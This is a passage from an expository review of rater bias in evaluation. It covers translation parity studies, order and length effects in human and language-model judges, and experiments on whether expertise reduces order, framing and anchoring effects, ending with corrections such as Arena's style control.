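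*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings from two professional translators with those from three language-technology researchers who were not translators. The raters ranked human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence, and could all see the previous and next sentences of the Chinese source. The main results cover 299 sentences originally written in Chinese. On TrueSkill, which turns rankings into scores much as Elo does, the human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 among the professionals and by 0.38 among the others. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25 between the professionals and 0.13 among the others.

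Microsoft's lead over Google was 69% as large among the non-translators as among the professionals, but the human translation's lead over Microsoft was only 37% as large. If the non-translators were simply noisier, both leads should have shrunk by the same factor. The difference suggests that they were more lenient towards the better machine translation in particular, which is how Toral and colleagues interpret it. With five raters and confidence intervals about 1 point wide on each score, noise could still explain the pattern.

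Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, varied how much text raters saw instead. Their raters, all professional translators, compared human and Microsoft machine translations of isolated sentences and of whole news articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better. Excluding ties, this group preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons (45.5%) and 104 of 178 article comparisons (58.4%). The increase of 12.9 points has a z of 2.5, again without adjusting for the same raters making many judgments. The adjustment matters here because only two translators made the sentence judgments in this group.

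Reading sentences in context revealed errors that can't be seen in a single sentence. In one article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system gave it three different names.

The table combines the three studies. Percentages are the share preferring the human translation, and the other figures are its lead in TrueSkill points.

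| Raters | Isolated sentences | Neighbouring source sentences visible | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual crowdworkers | no significant difference | not tested | not tested |
| Language-technology researchers | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |
| Professional translators | 45.5% | 1.05 | 58.4% |

Professionals who saw isolated sentences reached the same verdict as the crowd, so changing the raters alone did not overturn the claim of parity. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) brings the two experiments together and recommends attention to both raters and context. The experiments tested each factor separately, so the data do not show whether context matters more to professionals than to crowdworkers. Either answer is possible, because anyone who reads the whole article can notice that an app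 keeps changing its name, but it may take a translator to notice a connective that doesn't suit the argument. In 2018, Läubli and colleagues had already proposed testing crowdworkers on whole documents.

Their 2018 experiment does contain one comparison in which two groups of raters each judged both sentences and articles. The second group, native English speakers who did not see the Chinese source, judged which text was better English. Their preference for the human translation rose 7.6 points, from 61.6% for sentences to 69.2% for articles, compared with a rise of 12.9 points in the first group. The difference between these increases, the interaction, is 5.3 points with a margin of error of nearly 15, so it could be zero or substantial in either direction. The two groups also answered different questions, so even a precise estimate would be hard to attribute to the raters.

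Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had both crowdworkers and professional translators score sentences from 0 to 6 with the rest of the document in view. For English to German, crowdworkers scored human translations an average of 0.18 points above machine translations, while professionals scored them 1.11 points above. For Chinese to English, the gaps were 0.05 and 0.34. Seeing the document was evidently not enough to make crowdworkers judge like professionals. But neither group used the same scale without the document, so these results don't show whether seeing it affected the two groups differently.

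A second group of professionals marked every error instead of giving a score, and a formula converted the errors into penalty points (5 for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones). Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation and put the machine systems in almost the same order, so the choice of form hardly changed professionals' rankings. No crowdworkers used the error-marking form. It might make them read more closely and so partly make up for their lack of expertise, or it might overload them, as the three separate questions may have done to Wu and Aji's crowd.

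### Filling every cell with language models

Language models are the easiest raters to test for order effects. A model can judge the same pair in both orders without fatigue or memory of its first verdict, so missing data are easy to collect. But many judgments from one model still come from a single rater, so they measure that model's order effect precisely while revealing little about other models.

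In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and models choose between spoken replies from voice assistants. They kept 1,602 comparisons by people after quality checks. The position column is the share of choices for the top or first reply minus the share for the other, and the length column is the share for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter. The 95% margins are again calculated as if every choice were independent.

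| Raters | Position | Length |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.8 ± 5.5 points | +12.9 ± 5.7 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | +2.9 ± 3.7 points | +14.2 ± 3.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.7 ± 3.7 points | +4.1 ± 3.8 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | −3.0 ± 3.8 points | +17.3 ± 3.9 points |

Gemini favoured the first reply and people showed no clear preference, but the difference between them, 6.5 ± 6.7 points, narrowly misses statistical significance. The clearest interaction is between two models, with Gemini's effect 7.7 ± 5.3 points larger than Qwen's.

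Du and colleagues write that all the models favour longer replies, but their figures contradict their claim that the models do so substantially more than people. Gemini favoured longer replies 8.8 points less than people did, and the other two models did not differ significantly from people. A preference for length isn't strictly a presentation effect, because a longer reply usually has different content and may be better.

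The benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports results for twelve model judges from 2024 and 2025, half of which are shown in the table. Each judge compared up to 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with the answers shown in both orders, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

| Judge | Order effect | Verdicts unchanged by reversal | Valid verdicts in both orders |
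|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +48 points | 31% | 60% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | +24 points | 55% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +16 points | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 point | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | −1 point | 68% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | −7 points | 83% | almost 100% |

The average order effect across the twelve judges was +14 points, but few of them had an effect close to that. A developer who corrected GPT-5 by this average would make its labels worse. Qwen3-32B had almost no order effect overall, yet reversing the order of the answers changed about a third of its verdicts. Opposite shifts on different pairs may have cancelled out. Some of the changes could also be random, because Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one verdict per order.

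The last column shows the model equivalent of nonresponse. Qwen2.5-7B gave a usable verdict in both orders for only 60% of pairs, so its order effect on the other 40% is unknown.

The order effect also varied by criterion, averaging 20 points across judges for relevance and 6 for naturalness. The pairs were the same for every criterion, so differences between pairs cannot explain this. The effect was 20 to 21 points in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and 7 to 9 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to language, because the English part contains extra tasks and answers from older models.

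The human data are incomplete because one annotator labelled each pair in only one order, though a second person reviewed the label. Excluding ties, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. As with HelpSteer2, this could be because the A answers were better or because of their position. If position was the cause, a judge that shared the annotators' bias would score higher on the benchmark.

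### The same judge on different tasks

A model judge's order effect can vary greatly between tasks. In *EduBench* (2025), a set of educational tasks, GPT-4o chose the first answer three to seven times as often as the second, while QwQ chose each about equally often. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 11 models each compared 500 pairs of research proposals. Ten gave the same overall verdict in both orders between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45.0% of the time.

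Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o, one of five judges he tested between April and June 2025. He called position bias negligible in all five. He measured it by showing each judge two identical answers and allowing a tie. A judge that detects identical texts will call a tie, however strongly position affects its choices between different texts. Soumik's other results show that order did matter. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions and answers, GPT-4o called 4% of pairs a tie. When he ran each pair in both orders and counted disagreements as ties, the figure rose to 21%, so reversing the order changed at least 17% of the verdicts.

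In another paper whose title begins *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that position bias varied significantly between tasks, as well as between judges. They tested 15 model judges on 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 judgments in total. The bias depended only weakly on the length of the prompt but strongly on the difference in quality between the answers, as we would expect if order shifted the log-odds by a constant amount.

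People can find two answers hard to compare even when the answers are not close in quality. *FiRE* (2026), a benchmark of translation judges, separates pairs on which human annotators agreed from pairs on which they agreed less, and concludes that the difficulty of a pair and a judge's sensitivity to order are partly separate problems. People can disagree about two very different answers because they want different things, and a model may still choose between those answers consistently.

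Order also matters when a model scores a single answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked model judges to choose a score from a five-point list and varied the order of the scores. With the same prompts, different models favoured different positions in the list. The effect of order must therefore depend on the model, which is an interaction between rater and presentation.

### Markdown and two human readers

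Soumik also tested formatting. He had a model write 50 answers both as plain paragraphs and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text, and showed each pair in both orders. The score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for plain prose. It was +76 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +40 for Llama 3.3 and +10 for GPT-4o. The effect also varied by topic. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics but had no preference for creative writing, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing by 45 points.

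A preference for headings and bullet points could be reasonable if people find such answers easier to use. To check this, Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs themselves. One of them chose the markdown version in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, the five models chose it between 53% and 97% of the time. Soumik gives the human average a margin of 13 points, as if the 60 verdicts came from a large population. They came from two readers, one of whom designed the study, so they cannot show what people in general prefer, or whether crowdworkers and experts differ.

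A third person chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, and Soumik excluded these answers as random clicking. Including them would have lowered the preference for markdown only from 57% to 53%, because he had randomised the sides. But the exclusion greatly changed what the study could show about order. This person's order effect was 100 points, which would have made the average for the three raters about 33 points even if the other two had none.

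## Whether expertise protects against order and framing

Wu and Aji's 20 experts were too few to show whether experts react to order differently from crowdworkers. Larger tests in other fields have given experts and non-experts two versions of the same question. These tests cover survey topics, moral dilemmas and house prices, not AI answers, but they give a better idea of whether expertise reduces presentation effects.

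### The argument for protection

The first of the argument's two premises is that experts start with a firmer opinion. Suppose a person's final judgment is a weighted average of their own assessment and a hint from the presentation. People who are less sure of their own assessment have good reason to give the hint more weight. An estate agent who thinks a house is worth $100,000, sees an asking price of $140,000 and gives the asking price a quarter of the weight will say $110,000. A novice with the same first impression who gives the asking price three quarters of the weight will say $130,000.

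The second premise is that experts know what to look for. A pharmacist comparing two answers about a drug can check the dose in each, which doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Someone who doesn't know that the dose matters has to judge by something else, and the order may then affect their choice.

Both premises concern the ability to tell better answers from worse ones. The argument therefore predicts a smaller order effect when one answer is clearly better, but gives less reason to expect a smaller effect when the two are equally good.

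Philosophers have debated this argument more than anyone, because their methods depend on it. They often test a moral theory by asking whether its verdict on an invented case seems right. Experiments showed that irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases, change ordinary people's verdicts. Some philosophers replied with the *expertise defence*, which holds that trained philosophers would not make the same mistakes. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues objected in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010) that this is an empirical claim about what philosophical training does, and other researchers went on to test it.

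### Education, memory and survey answers

The oldest evidence for protection comes from surveys. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, predicted that people would choose an option more often when it was at the top of a list, especially people with less "cognitive sophistication". The theory behind this prediction, now known as *satisficing*, is that people who find a question tiring settle for the first acceptable option instead of considering them all.

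They tested the prediction with an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The survey asked people to choose the most desirable qualities in a child from a list, and different people saw the list in different orders. Both parts of the prediction held. The order also changed the correlations between items, but the underlying dimension of values that explained people's choices stayed essentially the same.

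Other survey experiments support the link less clearly. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981 that less educated people tended to show larger response-order effects, but none of the interactions with education they examined came close to statistical significance. Narayan and Krosnick (1996) found some evidence for the link. The difference between education levels may be small, or individual experiments may have had too few participants to detect it.

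Education is also a poor stand-in for expertise. A university degree doesn't make someone an expert on which qualities children should have. If graduates are less affected by the order of a list, it is probably because reading to the end takes them less effort. A crowdworker who reads both answers carefully might therefore be less affected by order than a busy specialist.

Better memory can even increase an order effect. Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues (2007) studied question order, where an earlier question influences the answer to a later one. The effect became smaller with age. Among older people, only those with high working memory showed it, presumably because people have to remember a question for it to influence their next answer. In some cases, the differences were large enough to reverse which age group seemed to hold an attitude more strongly.

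Both processes could occur when raters compare two long AI answers. A tired rater might settle for the first good answer, while a rater with an excellent memory might judge the second answer by the standard the first one set. Greater cognitive skill would reduce the first effect and increase the second.

### Philosophers and the runaway trolley

The best-known tests with experts use the trolley problem, a pair of cases in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing one other person's death. In the Switch case, someone diverts the vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone shoves a bystander into its path. Order here means which case people judge first, not which of two answers comes first on a screen. If order changes their judgments, that is still a presentation effect, because the content of the cases stays the same.

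In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. The table shows how many people judged Push and Switch morally equivalent.

| | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
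| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The order mattered because opinions about Switch are less stable. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, but people who have just accepted Switch often still condemn Push. Philosophers showed this order effect about as much as everyone else. The pattern was similar for two other kinds of moral dilemma.

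In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tested expertise under conditions meant to favor it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to reflect on every case, consider how they would respond to different wordings, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They also replaced Push with Drop, a trapdoor version, for half the participants.

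On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. Unlike most researchers in this field, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the interaction between expertise and order, and they found no significant difference in the size of the order effect between philosophers and others. Telling participants to reflect roughly doubled the time they took and made them less likely to judge the two cases equivalent (39% against 54%), but it didn't reduce the order effect.

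Having thought about the cases before didn't help either. Of the philosophers, 77% knew the trolley problem and a related moral principle, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these subgroups had significantly smaller order effects than the other philosophers. This casts some doubt on the premise about firm opinions, although people may be wrong about how stable their opinions are.

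The null result doesn't rule out a moderate difference, however. When the outcome was whether people judged the two cases equivalent, the order effect tended to be smaller for philosophers (p = 0.08). The published coefficients imply a difference of roughly 0.4 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from about 0 to about 1. The average order effect was 0.9, so expertise could still protect substantially against order on this measure. But in the 2012 study, order affected philosophers slightly more than other academics, so the direction of the difference isn't consistent across the two studies.

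The results for ethics specialists are more consistent. In 2015, the order of the cases changed their equivalence judgments by 30 percentage points (from 26% to 56%), compared with 10 points among other philosophers (from 42% to 52%). This 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 21 points and is one of eleven such comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. Yet order also affected ethicists the most in 2012. If specialising in ethics greatly reduced order effects, two results in the opposite direction would be surprising.

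Expertise could also create a new effect. In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later accepted a general principle that distinguishes Push from Switch. When the order had encouraged them to judge the cases differently, 62% accepted the principle, compared with 46% when it had not, as if they were choosing a principle to justify their verdicts. The effect did not reappear in 2015, when the corresponding figures were 59% and 62%.

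Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that these experiments give the two groups different tasks. Philosophers have seen the cases before and non-philosophers mostly haven't, so philosophers could be reporting an old judgment while non-philosophers form a new one. This makes it hard to explain why the effects are similar in both groups. But remembering an old judgment should make answers more stable, and raters of AI outputs rarely have one to remember because nearly every pair of outputs is new to them.

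### Lives saved and lives lost

The 2015 experiment also tested framing, using a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Program A saves 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half the participants instead read the same programs described by how many people would die. Another version of the problem concerned a nuclear accident. The table shows the share of participants who chose the risky program, B, in whichever version they saw first.

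| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The framing effects in the two groups differ by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 10. In log-odds, the philosophers' effect could be anywhere from about a sixth smaller than the other academics' to about two fifths larger. This null result is more informative than the one for the trolley cases because it leaves little room for expertise to protect against framing. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, so warning raters that wording can sway them may achieve little.

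One reply is that the experts made no mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss an argument by David Mandel that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". If so, the safe program really is better under the first wording and worse under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should have affected the second problem each person saw in the same way. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those typical of the opposite wording, which suggests that the first problem had influenced them.

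Research on other groups also suggests that expertise does not protect against framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger that found no significant link between the type of participant and the size of framing effects. They also cite an experiment by Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014) in which intelligence analysts were more likely than students and other adults to show a framing effect in the disease problem.

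Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of presentations by giving moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. They published their analysis plan in advance. In one scenario, they asked whether a man on a pier should make a noise to divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. The question ended either with the swimmers "being saved" or with the fisherman "being killed".

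Across the five scenarios, framing changed both groups' answers. The effect was smaller among philosophers, but not significantly. Framing had the largest effect in the disease problem, the only scenario where it clearly affected philosophers. Because laypeople also responded to the wording of the shark question, Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have a genuine advantage in some cases.

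The evidence for that advantage is weak. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other without the groups differing significantly. Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether the role of expertise varied across the five framings, and the result was not significant (p = 0.064). Wiegmann also acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing five effects, though he would bet on it replicating. As the researchers say, nobody can yet predict from first principles which framings will affect experts less.

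Moral dilemmas test the first premise of the argument better than the second, because they have no agreed answer for an expert to know. Philosophical training may also teach something narrower than good judgment. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a University of Warsaw study that followed philosophy undergraduates and other students for three and a half years. The researchers concluded that the philosophy students' verdicts differed because they had learned the standard interpretation of particular cases, not because they had developed better intuitions. By analogy, a doctor may resist a misleading presentation when an answer contains a familiar medical error, but be as easily swayed by tone as anyone else when choosing between two correct answers.

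Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish "immune" experts from "informed" ones. The distinction is useful for hiring raters. A doctor's ability to notice wrong doses is a good reason for a developer to want the doctor's labels, even if order affects the doctor as much as it affects a crowdworker, but it is not a reason to stop randomising the order.

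### House prices and other anchors

Estate agents have market prices to learn from, so the second premise should fit them better. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had agents and students tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except for the listing price. Both groups gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*, in which a number people see first pulls their own estimate toward it.

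According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The estimates rose by 49 cents for every extra dollar on the listing. If each estimate was a weighted average, the agents gave the listing price almost as much weight as everything else they knew about the house. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later study of agents and students, reports a larger figure for agents, 67%.

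These results show that experts are not immune, but whether they are as susceptible as novices depends on how far each group's judgments moved. A listing price is also real evidence, since sellers usually have some idea of what their house is worth. An agent who ignored it completely might make worse estimates. The position of an AI answer on a screen contains no such information when the order is random.

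Wider research on anchoring is more favourable to experts. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports that earlier studies had variously found weaker, similar and stronger anchoring among experts. To address this inconsistency, the researchers ran two preregistered experiments in which they created the expertise themselves before people made a series of perceptual estimates. The experts anchored less than the novices. This design avoids a problem with every comparison between professions, where people who become philosophers or estate agents differ from others in many ways besides their training.

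Other evidence also suggests that knowledge reduces anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which those who felt more knowledgeable anchored less. A related preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, lists knowledge among the factors that reduce anchoring across some 2,600 published effects. The abstract of the journal version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, lists most of the same factors but not knowledge. The preprint also includes a study of 1,968 people, apparently the same one, so these sources don't independently confirm each other.

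*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects the size of the anchoring effect. It also describes an earlier meta-analysis of negotiations, where the average effect was smaller among professional negotiators but the difference was not significant.

Expertise may protect people better in numerical estimation than in moral dilemmas because an estimate has a correct value, and knowledge can bring people closer to it. If so, expertise would protect raters of AI answers on questions with checkable facts, but little or not at all on questions of taste. This conjecture draws on two separate literatures, and nobody seems to have tested it within a single one.

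A job title is a crude measure of protection against bias. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) note in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility* that doctors with similar expertise have differed in how susceptible they were in experiments.

### Philosophers and students who moved in opposite directions

A few experiments suggest that expertise can reverse a presentation effect. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, varied whether a moral dilemma was about "you" or about someone else. In their first experiment, a captain is about to execute 20 captives but offers to free the others if a visitor shoots one. The researchers asked 40 undergraduates and 62 professional philosophers whether the visitor was morally obliged to shoot. In a second experiment, they asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to throw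 the switch in the trolley problem. The table gives the share who said yes.

| | "You" | Someone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captives, students | 19% | 53% | −34 points |
| Captives, philosophers | 36% | 9% | +27 points |
| Trolley, students in an earlier study | 65% | 90% | −25 points |
| Trolley, philosophers | 89% | 64% | +25 points |

Tobia and colleagues tested students and philosophers separately and found a significant effect in each group. For the captives scenario, a direct calculation gives an interaction of 61 points with a margin of about 35, which is statistically clear despite the small sample. Because the effect runs in opposite directions in the two groups, no change of scale could remove the interaction. A correction based on the students would have made the philosophers' answers worse.

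The second experiment is weaker. Its student figures come from a 2008 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, so the two groups took part in different studies. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the 2008 study, and it failed. If the students' true effect is zero, the only effect left is the philosophers' 25 points, with a margin of error of about 23 points.

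Later results conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a follow-up by Tobia, Stich and another colleague that found the reversal again. It also reported that a clean smell in the room shifted philosophers' and non-philosophers' judgments in opposite directions. But Horvath and Wiegmann tested the change from "you" to someone else as one of five framings and found no clear effect in either group. Their study was larger and preregistered, so it is better evidence. The reversal may have been a chance result, or it may depend on details of particular scenarios.

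Educational psychologists have a better-established example of reversal. In 2003 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named the *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders more knowledgeable learners. They argue that beginners need the guidance to make sense of the material, while those who already understand it waste effort reconciling the guidance with what they know. A worked example with every step written out may therefore help a beginner but slow down a more advanced student.

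A rating form with detailed definitions and prompts could have a similar effect, helping crowdworkers but hindering specialists. This is an analogy, because the research is about how much people learn, not which of two answers they prefer. In Wu and Aji's experiment, asking three separate questions seemed to have the opposite effect, helping experts distinguish between answers but hindering crowdworkers. This may be because extra questions give raters more work but no more guidance.

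### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert rater" can mean someone who knows the subject, has long practice at rating, or uses AI systems heavily. A cardiologist may never have rated an AI answer, a crowdworker may have compared thousands of answers without knowing any cardiology, and a student may talk to a chatbot every day without knowing cardiology or having rated answers. There is no reason to expect these three kinds of expert to react to presentation in the same way.

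The studies of philosophers and estate agents suggest that subject expertise offers unreliable protection, though it can clearly help raters tell better answers from worse ones when an answer contains errors that only a specialist would notice. Wu and Aji's experts had little subject expertise of this kind.

Practice at rating could help by giving people a stable standard. Karpinska's teachers, for example, needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. But people also learn shortcuts through practice. In the surveys that Bach and colleagues analysed, people gave fewer yes answers when they could learn that a yes led to more questions. A worker who earns a fixed price per comparison might similarly learn that reading the first answer and skimming the second is usually enough. With experience, this worker would become faster and more susceptible to order. Familiarity with a type of question,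 which is different from practice at rating, gave the philosophers no detectable protection.

Heavy use of AI is the least studied of the three. Power users have seen many AI answers and may recognise common faults, such as an invented reference, in either position. They may also have higher standards, which alone can reverse the order effect under the sensation-weighting model. The share of "both are bad" votes on Arena has risen, which fits the idea that standards rise with experience. But that share covers all visitors, and it could also have risen because different people now visit the site or because visitors ask different things.

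Beck and colleagues found that crowdworkers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors in suggestions attributed to AI. That finding concerns attitudes rather than use, and power users may not view AI more favourably than casual users do. If they do, a label such as "written by AI" might make them more lenient than casual users. The label might instead make them stricter if frequent use has shown them how often chatbots are wrong.

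No published experiment appears to have randomised the order or framing of the same AI answers for both power users and casual users and compared the effects. Claims that either group is more susceptible are therefore guesses. Comparing experts with crowdworkers does not fill this gap, because specialists hired through a labelling company may differ from crowdworkers in subject knowledge, rating practice, AI use, pay and time per task all at once.

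## Why a correction from one pool can fail on another

This lack of evidence matters when developers want to correct labels from a small, expensive pool using a bias measured in a larger, cheaper one. Wu and Aji's 200 expert comparisons are compatible with an order effect anywhere from −21 to +3 points, a range too wide to base a correction on. Their 5,280 crowd comparisons estimate the crowd's effect to within about 3 points.

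The reasoning behind such a borrowed correction has three premises:

1. The developer has measured the bias correctly in pool A.
2. The bias comes from the presentation, not from the raters.
3. Removing the bias removes error and leaves people's preferences alone.

If all three premises are true, the developer should subtract the same amount from pool B's labels. But a careful experiment in pool A supports only the claim that the bias was measured correctly there.

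### Getting the figure right in the first pool

An order effect is easy to measure correctly because a developer can randomize which answer comes first. Data collected for another purpose may not allow this. For instance, the 5.1-point gap in HelpSteer2-Preference may have nothing to do with position. Subtracting it could introduce an error into the original pool, even before the correction is applied to another pool.

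The effect of length is harder to isolate because researchers can't randomly assign length to existing answers. They can write long and short versions of the same answer, as Wu and Aji did, but public leaderboards estimate the effect from ordinary votes. That estimate is too large if longer answers also tend to be better. Removing the raters who seem most biased can also distort the estimate, because it hides part of the effect among those who remain.

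### When the bias comes from the raters

Suppose crowdworkers lean towards the first answer by 0.4 in log-odds and experts lean towards the second by 0.2. When experts compare two equally good answers, they choose the first 45% of the time instead of 50%. A developer who subtracts the crowd's 0.4 from the experts' −0.2 gets −0.6, which lowers the first answer's share to 35% and triples the error from 5 percentage points to 15.

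The next table shows what happens to expert labels with different true shifts when a developer subtracts 0.4.

| Experts' true order shift | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The borrowed correction helps only if the experts' shift has the same sign as the crowd's and is more than half as large. If the experts' shift were 0.9, for example, subtracting the crowd's 0.4 would still cut the error from 0.9 to 0.5. A developer therefore doesn't need identical pools, but does need some evidence about the direction and rough size of the new pool's bias.

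A wrong correction for order does more damage when the order is unbalanced. Suppose models X and Y write equally good answers, and experts see X's answer first in 80% of comparisons. Without a correction, X trails by 0.12 in log-odds. With the crowd's correction, it trails by 0.37. If X came first half the time, both figures would be zero, because the errors in the two positions would cancel. Borrowed corrections for order are therefore riskiest in old datasets with an unbalanced order, where developers also most need a correction.

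According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March the site has turned a tenth of its direct-chat sessions, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into comparisons between two random models. Arena found that votes from these sessions favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one used earlier in the conversation. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimated both terms from the data.

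Arena calls these biases new, which suggests that it had not seen them in its ordinary comparisons. If so, a correction taken from the ordinary votes would have missed them, and applying the new position term to the ordinary votes would have created a bias. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. The visitors may be different people, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about code. Arena also discards sessions where the visitor skips the vote, so every remaining vote picks a winner.

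### Style control and the difference between error and preference

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) call a feature of a situation a *frame* only if it doesn't change which option people would rather have. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes what they want. The order of two answers meets this requirement because it can't make either answer better, but length and formatting may not, because they are part of the answer.

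Arena adjusts for them using a method called *style control*. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes:

log-odds of choosing the left answer = (s_left − s_right) + c × length difference

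The length difference is the left answer's length minus the right answer's, divided by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The program estimates the coefficient c and all the models' scores together. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual, the program attributes the extra wins to length rather than to the model.

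Length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and style control would then remove some of the credit it earned for quality.

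The same difficulty arises with tone. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added terms for emojis and for five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. Positive answers generally did better, but very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. The researchers suggest that people had asked for very negative answers, with prompts such as "Roast me", so a harsh tone made the answer good for them.

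Style control also applies the same coefficients to every voter. Suppose model X writes longer answers than model Y, and the two are otherwise equally good. Casual users cast 80% of the votes and give the longer answer a bonus of 0.5 in log-odds. Engineers cast the other 20% and don't care about length. The shared estimate of the length effect is about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4.

| | True length bonus | Left after subtracting 0.4 | X's adjusted win rate |
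|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | +0.5 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Engineers | 0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Everyone | about +0.4 | about 0 | about 50% |

The combined ranking is correct, with X and Y equal. But a developer who used the shared coefficient to rank models for engineers would place X well behind Y, even though engineers' votes split evenly. Fitting a separate length term for each group would solve this.

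Separate terms would not show whether the casual users' bonus for length was a mistake. Some may choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, without reading it. Others may be beginners who need every step explained. X wins 62% of casual users' votes before any adjustment, and for the beginners among them that lead reflects a real benefit. Style control removes that part of the lead along with the part that comes from users who were only impressed by length. The adjusted score estimates which model people would choose if both wrote at the same length, but a developer choosing a model for beginners may care more about the unadjusted score.

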